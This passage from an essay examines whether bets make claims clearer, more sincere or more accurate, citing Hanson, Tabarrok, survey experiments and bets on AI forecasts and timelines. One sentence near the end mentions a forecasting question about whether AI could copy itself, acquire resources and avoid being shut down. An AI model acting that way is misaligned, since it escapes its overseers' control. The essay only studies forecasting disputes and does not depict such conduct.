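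Since people do bet, at least one of these assumptions must be false. Tirole lists the possibilities: someone enjoys risk, is hedging, or is irrational, or the parties have different priors. Enjoyment can explain a bet for a bottle of wine, and hedging can explain Hawking's. Neither is a likely reason to stake $200,000 on the US growth rate. Different priors or faulty reasoning more plausibly explain the large bets on AI.

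Cowen and Hanson think that people disagree mostly because each believes he reasons better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) tested a related explanation by giving participants in an experiment enough information to reach agreement, but disagreement persisted. They used information properly when they received it directly but gave it too little weight when they had to infer it from what others did. A bettor who makes the same mistake will learn too little from an opponent's willingness to bet.

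Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also still disagreed about their Mathematical Olympiad forecasts after discussing them. Christiano settled on 8% after Yudkowsky had already said "at least 16%". This would be consistent with Aumann's theorem if their priors differed, but an outsider could not tell from that difference whose prior to trust.

### How much one result should count

An outsider can instead compare how well the two forecasts predicted the outcome. If one forecaster gives an event a 16% chance and the other gives it 8%, and the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2, in favour of the first, which is one bit of evidence. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10, in favour of the second, which is 0.13 bits. By this measure, Yudkowsky gained about eight times as much credit from the Olympiad gold as Christiano would have gained if no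 AI had won.

Christiano had agreed to this scoring in advance, rounding his own possible gain to an eighth of a bit. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he also encouraged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he wanted more credit. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold medal, but Christiano would have gained 0.4 bits without one.

One bit of evidence would move an observer who trusted the two equally to 2:1 odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano first suggested that readers update by this much. A commenter thought a ratio of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. The calculation measures how well two numbers predicted one event, and a number someone chose after a few hours' thought may not represent their general view of AI.

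It takes many bets to tell which of two forecasts as close as 16% and 8% is better. If the true chance is 16% each time, the first forecaster gains one bit of evidence in 16% of bets and loses 0.13 bits in the other 84%, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per bet. Ten-to-one evidence is 3.32 bits, so reaching it takes about 67 independent bets on average. If the true chance is 8%, the second forecaster needs about 82. If the forecasts were 80% and 20% and one of them was correct, three bets would usually be enough. Christiano wished that he and Yudkowsky had more bets and that his own forecast had been closer to 50%. These counts assume independent bets, so more bets on AI would help less if the same advance decided many of them.

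The statistician Glenn Shafer has proposed measuring scientific evidence by how much a bet multiplies the money risked. Someone who doubts a stated probability bets against it at odds that would be fair if the probability were correct. Their betting score is the money they end with divided by the money they risked, and a higher score is stronger evidence against the stated probability.

Suppose Yudkowsky had set aside $1 to test Christiano's 8%, which implies fair odds of 11.5:1. If he had bet 8.7 cents at those odds and kept the rest, he would have ended up with $2 if there was a gold medal and 91 cents if there wasn't. His scores of 2 and 0.91 equal the earlier likelihood ratios (0.16/0.08 and 0.84/0.92). Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive, so a score of 2 would be very weak evidence against the 8%.

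When a bettor carries the money forward from one bet to the next, the scores multiply. A bettor's overall score includes the losses as well as the wins. Someone who puts $1 on each of 20 claims, loses 19 times and then collects $20 has only recovered the money staked, for an overall score of 1. Researchers can hide their failures more easily with conventional statistical tests. A researcher who tests 20 false claims at the usual 5% level can expect about one to pass by luck, and may publish only that one.

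Shafer's bettor can use play money and doesn't have to believe anything, because the score measures the evidence against a stated probability. Medlock risked $26,000 and was due to receive that plus $1 million, about 39 times his stake. That score is strong evidence against the 97% probability that Srinivasan's terms implied, but Srinivasan had never said he believed that figure.

### What a refusal shows

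When forecasters refuse to bet, people sometimes accuse them of not believing their own forecasts. The accusation is sometimes reasonable. Someone who claims to be 95% sure but refuses a $100 bet at even odds is giving up an average gain of $90, by their own estimate.

People can have many honest reasons to refuse a bet. The other person may know more, as Tirole's speaker should suspect. The terms may be unclear, as one reader complained about Helm-Burger's offer. A long bet may lock up money. Some people dislike gambling or already have too much at stake in the outcome.

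Refusing a bet is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that insincere people are more likely to refuse than sincere ones. Suppose that one in five people who make a bold forecast don't mean it, and that 90% of them would refuse a particular bet. If 60% of the sincere forecasters would refuse it too, a refusal raises the chance of insincerity from 20% to only 27%. If the stakes are small, the terms are clear and a trusted judge has agreed to serve, perhaps only 10% of sincere forecasters would refuse, and a refusal would raise the chance to 69%.

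A critic can learn more by asking for a counteroffer than by accepting a refusal. When Scott Alexander offered to move Freddie deBoer's bet from 2029 to 2036, he showed that he objected mainly to the date. A refusal alone could have meant that Alexander doubted his own forecasts.

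## Do bets make claims clearer, more sincere or more accurate?

Alexander's counteroffer narrowed a broad disagreement with deBoer to a question about dates. Advocates of betting expect it to do much more than narrow disputes, and one of the most complete arguments for it began as a complaint about universities.

### The case for betting

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story, whether or not it turns out to be right. He proposed "idea futures", prediction markets on disputed scientific questions, and found a precedent from about 1651. The British medical schools had shut out physicians who used chemical remedies, and these physicians challenged their rivals to divide 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers by lot. Each side would treat half of them and stake 300 florins, and the number of funerals would decide the winner.

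Hanson also imagines a market on the work of Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists took it seriously. Some of his contemporaries probably found the theory plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. If Wegener had offered to bet at 4:1 that geologists would vindicate him within a century, he would have been claiming at least a 20% chance. His opponents would have had to leave that estimate unchallenged or bet against him to lower it.

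In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), Alex Tabarrok argued that a willingness to bet signals honest belief, because betting costs an insincere person more than a sincere one. He was responding to a dispute during that year's US presidential election. The television host Joe Scarborough had called the forecaster Nate Silver a joke for giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance in what Scarborough considered a 50–50 race. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered to bet $1,000, and later $2,000, with the money going to the Red Cross. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which published Silver's blog, objected to the offer, and Tabarrok wrote his piece in reply.

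Suppose two people both say that an event is 90% likely, but one of them privately thinks 60%. Someone offers each of them an $80 ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The sincere person expects to gain $10 by buying it, while the other expects to lose $20. That expected loss is the tax on the insincere claim, and it will silence the insincere forecaster only if making the claim was worth less than $20 to them.

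Tabarrok also suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, and choose his side at random, so that Silver would have no interest in who won the election but a strong interest in an accurate forecast. Only the first of these effects follows. If Silver believed that Obama had an 80% chance but published 70%, a ticket paying $1 if Obama won would be priced at 70 cents, 10 cents less than Silver thought it was worth. He would expect to gain 10 cents as a buyer and lose 10 cents as a seller, so if his side were random, the false forecast would cost him nothing on average, although his pay would vary a little more. It would cost him money on average only if an opponent chose his side.

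Hanson and Tabarrok between them claim that betting makes people more precise, sincere and accurate. Advocates also expect it to make people quicker to change their minds. A bet could have any of these effects without the others. Most of the experiments have studied markets or payments for correct answers, and their results may not apply to a bet between two people, which Hanson called "a very thin market".

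### Precision

Two opponents can bet only on terms that both accept, and vague writing rarely provides such terms. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek's complaint that bloggers often convey an attitude towards a position without making any specific criticism of it. They would have to make a specific criticism to agree on a bet.

*A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (Rogers, 2022) gives an invented example of how this happens. Two groups of researchers disagree about whose climate model better predicts the number of large storms in the United States in the 2020s. That question is too vague for either group to commit to a forecast. They notice that one model allows for as many as 300 tornadoes in Kansas in 2024 and the other does not, so they agree to forecast whether there will be at least 300.

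Rogers, a physicist, would award reputation points rather than money to people who pose good questions, predict the answers and agree on the outcomes. The researchers become precise because they have opponents and something to lose, and the risk to their reputation may be enough. The drawback is that precision has narrowed their question from a whole country over a decade to one state in one year.

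A stake does not guarantee clear terms. Garrett Lisi and Frank Wilczek bet each other $1,000 over superparticles, but their only written record was a tweet that confused detection with discovery. Hanson expected markets to do better because they could pay people to write good questions. Whoever wrote a question would earn a royalty from its traders, who would prefer writers known for clear wording. A question could also include "too vague to judge" as an answer that traders could bet on.

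Careful judging is expensive, so Hanson proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose traders have $10 in a market, the judge charges $5, and the judge's fee is capped at 10% of the pot. The whole $10 is staked on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the stake wins, 10% of the pot covers the judge's fee. If it loses, every ticket is worthless and nobody needs a judge. Traders still face the prospect of careful judging, but they pay for it only a fifth of the time.

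Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage could use something like this. Their bet is for $22,000, but testing all ten of their tasks at the full allowance would cost about $10 million. Under the same 10% limit, they would need a pot of $100 million, and would have to gamble their $22,000 on a chance of about 1 in 4,500 of winning it. Hanson accepted that most people would not want to bet on those terms.

### Sincerity

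The best experiments on sincerity paid people to answer factual questions about politics. Democrats and Republicans often answer these differently, for example on whether inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether partisans believe the answers they give. One group got no reward for correct answers, while each correct answer improved the other group's chances of winning an Amazon gift card in a raffle.

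The raffle reduced the gap between the parties by about 55%. In a second experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

In Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), Tabarrok took the experiments as evidence that people had not believed their original answers. The payments for "don't know" suggest a slightly different explanation, that many people had no belief to report and had guessed in their own party's favour. A person who turns down a bet may likewise be admitting ignorance.

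*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. In surveys in 2004 and 2008, the researchers asked 2,129 Americans about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's own party minus the percentage that were wrong against it. The bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 when respondents were offered $1 or $2 for each correct answer.

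In 2008 a third group received no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to be accurate. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people who received $2 per answer and 9.9 for those who received neither the money nor the message. The margins of error are wide, so money could still reduce bias somewhat more than the message does, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

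Both methods worked about half as well when the questions mentioned President George W. Bush, but the difference could be due to chance. Public bets on AI may resemble those questions more than the neutral ones, because people who follow the bettors usually know which side each is on.

The effect of money also depends on what it rewards. In another experiment, people could earn money if a reader rated their messages as truthful. They were 7 percentage points more likely to send a false message when the false message suited the reader's party than when the true one did. Hanson had made a similar complaint about academics, whose careers depend on what their colleagues currently think of their work. A bet pays according to the outcome, so pleasing an audience does not help a bettor win.

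Someone may still bet to please an audience. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, compares small bets to loyalty to a sports team, since the reward for both is mostly pride. He would judge what a person really thinks by whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time. Tabarrok replies on the blog that people have opinions on far more questions than their investments could reflect, and that even small bets change what people say.

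The survey experiments support Tabarrok's view that even small sums can discourage insincerity. But the researchers paid people for private answers, which could not bring anyone publicity. Balaji Srinivasan spent $1.5 million on a public bet to draw attention to his warning about the economy, and having that much money at stake did not stop him from offering odds he later backed away from.

A sincere bettor can also be badly wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. People were wrong far too often when they claimed to be certain. They were still willing to stake money on their stated confidence, so the offer of a bet showed that they were sincere but did not make them less overconfident.

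### Accuracy

Paying people can make them try harder, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. In the experiments by Prior and colleagues, payment raised the share of correct answers only from 32.3% to 36.5%. It made no difference to the answers of people who knew little about politics. Markets might do better because they combine many people's knowledge and let the best-informed people trade the most.

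Anna Dreber, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, tested this in psychology. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the idea came up in a bar, where she called a well-known study "cute, but unlikely to be true". A friend, Thomas Pfeiffer, told her about Hanson's paper. She and her colleagues then set up markets in which researchers traded contracts on whether published findings would hold up when another team repeated the experiment.

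If a final price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the market was right about 29 of 41 findings, or 71%. A survey of the traders beforehand was right 58% of the time. But 25 of the 41 findings failed to replicate, so someone who had predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time.

The market's advantage over the survey nearly disappeared with more data. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects, which covered 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time. Their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answer. Most of the useful information was already in the researchers' survey answers.

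Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that traders who have not run an experiment contribute only opinions, which cannot establish whether a hypothesis is true. The markets were still right 73% of the time, so these opinions could help a funding agency choose which findings to test again, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

Real money may not be necessary even in a market. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money exchange with a play-money exchange on 208 American football games in the 2003 season and found them equally accurate. Both would have finished in the top 12 of a contest with about 2,000 individual forecasters. The researchers suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, but that play money gives more weight to those who use information well, because traders can become rich in it only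 by having been right before.

Forecasters can also work without a market. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll. The organisers ranked traders by their earnings and poll participants by the accuracy of their probabilities. Market prices beat the simple average of the poll. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is also when people usually bet on AI timelines.

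A bet between two people lacks most of what makes a market accurate, because no crowd averages out errors or corrects the odds. There is also much less data on how accurate such bets are. Hanson cites the betting record of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather. Corbyn bet against a bookmaker whose odds came from Britain's weather service. Over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month, with an average return of more than 90%. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how independent the bets were. Corbyn's winnings were good evidence that the odds were wrong, but much weaker evidence for his theory.

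Long Bets has the best-documented collection of bets between individuals, but they are all at even odds, so one can't use them to test whether the bettors are calibrated. At most, one could test whether people who publish predictions win more often than their challengers. Of the 29 bets registered by February 2017, publishers could easily win anywhere from 10 to 19 even if they were no better at predicting than their challengers.

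Some individual results are still informative. In the ten years of Warren Buffett's bet, his index fund gained about 126%, while the five funds of hedge funds his opponent had chosen all did worse, gaining about 36% on average. Other results are less clear. The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that an act of bioterrorism or a biological accident starting by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. Whether the Covid-19 pandemic counts depends on whether it began with a laboratory accident, which is still in dispute.

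### Changing one's mind

Matthew Barnett and Daniel Litt both conceded bets on AI more than two years before the deadline, so betting does not always stop people from admitting mistakes. But neither had a financial reason to concede early. If Litt still thought he had a 5% chance of winning, waiting would have been worth $50 on average, because he would have had a 5% chance of keeping his $750 and gaining $250. He presumably conceded out of honesty or concern for his reputation.

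A trader in a market has a better incentive to change their mind than someone with a private bet, who usually has nobody to sell their side to. If a trader bought a contract at 60 cents and now thinks it is worth 30, they can limit the loss by selling at the current price of 40. The trader does better by changing their mind before others do.

Placing a bet can make people more confident in it. In 1968 the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. People about to place a $2 bet typically gave a rating of about 3.5, while people who had just placed one gave about 4.8, although betting had given them no new information about the horses. Hanson acknowledged that a stake might bias people towards their own side, but thought academics already had the same problem with theories they had publicly supported.

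An offer to bet can also lead someone to withdraw a claim for reasons unrelated to the evidence. After Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a warning by offering to bet on seven milestones, the poster retracted the warning, saying that it had not been constructive, and praised the bet as an example of specific, constructive discussion. Barnett and Besiroglu's terms were clearer than the warning, but their forecast turned out to be too cautious.

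### Forecasts without a stake

A scoring rule rewards honest probabilities without needing anyone on the other side. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

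The last part does not depend on what the person says, so they can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%. A bet at even odds would not distinguish a belief of 70% from one of 90%.

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast 11 questions about the following year. Epoch AI later reviewed the 421 responses. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives some of the median forecasts.

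| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended research problems in machine learning | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
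| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly good, although none of the forecasters had to find someone to bet against. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A bet on these scores between a short-timeline and a long-timeline forecaster would have been weak evidence of whose timeline was right. Some people with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think it matters less.

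The median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the $4.7 billion total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. An opponent in a bet who noticed the old figure would have had a reason to keep quiet and bet on high revenue, whereas survey organisers have no such reason to hide a mistake.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also published forecasts for 2026. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second.

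Cotra scored her predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026) on August 13. AI had already done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and was close to making a coherent four-minute film. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it could not yet plan a wedding for 100 guests or match a top player at a new card game. Cotra thought AI had reached milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

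The last of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI had proved enough new results for Cotra to count this as done "in spirit", but several people told her that it could not explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She judged her own forecast and ruled against herself, which is easier with nothing at stake. An opponent with money at stake would have had a reason to insist on a definition beforehand.

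Litt had bet $750 on a very similar question, and he conceded in the same month. Both changed their minds after the same run of AI proofs, though only Litt had money at risk. Two cases prove little, but they give no sign that the money affected how quickly Litt changed his mind.

When people state their probabilities, they may also find they have less to bet on than they thought. One reader offered to bet Cotra up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. But Cotra had given only a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, so at even odds she would have taken the same side as the reader.

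### Experiments that opponents design together

Opponents can also agree on a test and carry it out together, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted and called adversarial collaboration. Christof Koch's side and its rivals heard about one such experiment on the day Koch conceded to David Chalmers.

Kahneman used adversarial collaboration to settle a dispute of his own. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. Happiness kept rising for most people, but among the least happy fifth it levelled off at about $100,000. A bet on whether happiness levels off would have produced a winner but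 given them no reason to look for the group in which it does.

The method has been less successful with AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

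The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. If no better short-term question exists, a bet on this one would be well worth making as a forecast but would leave nearly all of the argument unsettled.

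### What the critics object to

Bettors prefer questions that will settle soon and cleanly, and those are often not the important ones. Hanson replied that people buy forty-year bonds at the age of fifty because they can sell them at any time. Bettors can do the same only if there is a market for their bets. He calculated that the price of a contract on a ten-year question should move about as much each day as the price of a share. He also admitted that a market would offer little reward for being right about a question that takes a century to settle. He wrote that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it.

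Betting also favours people with money to spare. Andrew Ho can risk $200,000 on the US growth rate, while someone equally well informed may not be able to risk $500. Hanson answered that wealthy people who bet carelessly lose their wealth, though he accepted that the rich would have more influence in his markets, as they do elsewhere. He thought almost anyone could risk $10 a year to build a public record. Such a record would be enough to measure accuracy, but an offer of $10 would attract far less attention than Ho's.

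Some people are more willing to bet than others. Cowen worried in 2009 that an obligation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson similarly distinguished suggesting an interesting idea from insisting that others accept it. Challengers may ignore that distinction. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado sympathised with Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers. Dourado already received frequent belligerent or eccentric challenges and thought that many times more would be exhausting.

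Even advocates of betting make fewer bets than one might expect. When someone on Twitter asked Caplan why, he replied that getting people who are wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). To make losing less embarrassing, he wrote a Bettor's Oath, in which he promises not to shame an opponent who loses. He reasons that a person who bets and loses has more honour than people who never risk anything on what they say (Econlib, 2013). The oath may reassure opponents who fear humiliation, but it gives those who think the terms are bad no reason to bet.

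A bet can also take the place of an argument. One reader complained that Barnett and Besiroglu had given no reasons for doubting short timelines, and that their bet let them look calm and responsible while people sounding the alarm looked desperate. Barnett replied that they had intended "a bet, and only a bet". He agreed that the forum benefited from arguments too, but thought people would make fewer bets if they had to spend many hours on an argument for each one.

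His point about the time it takes to write out an argument is fair, and a bet without reasons is still more informative than a vague prediction. But in this case skipping that work mattered. Barnett had not read the problems in the MATH benchmark when he offered to bet on it, even though he was putting money at stake. After he changed his mind, he went through the milestones one by one and explained what was wrong with each prediction. That was close to the argument his readers had asked for, and if he had written it first, he might not have offered the bet.
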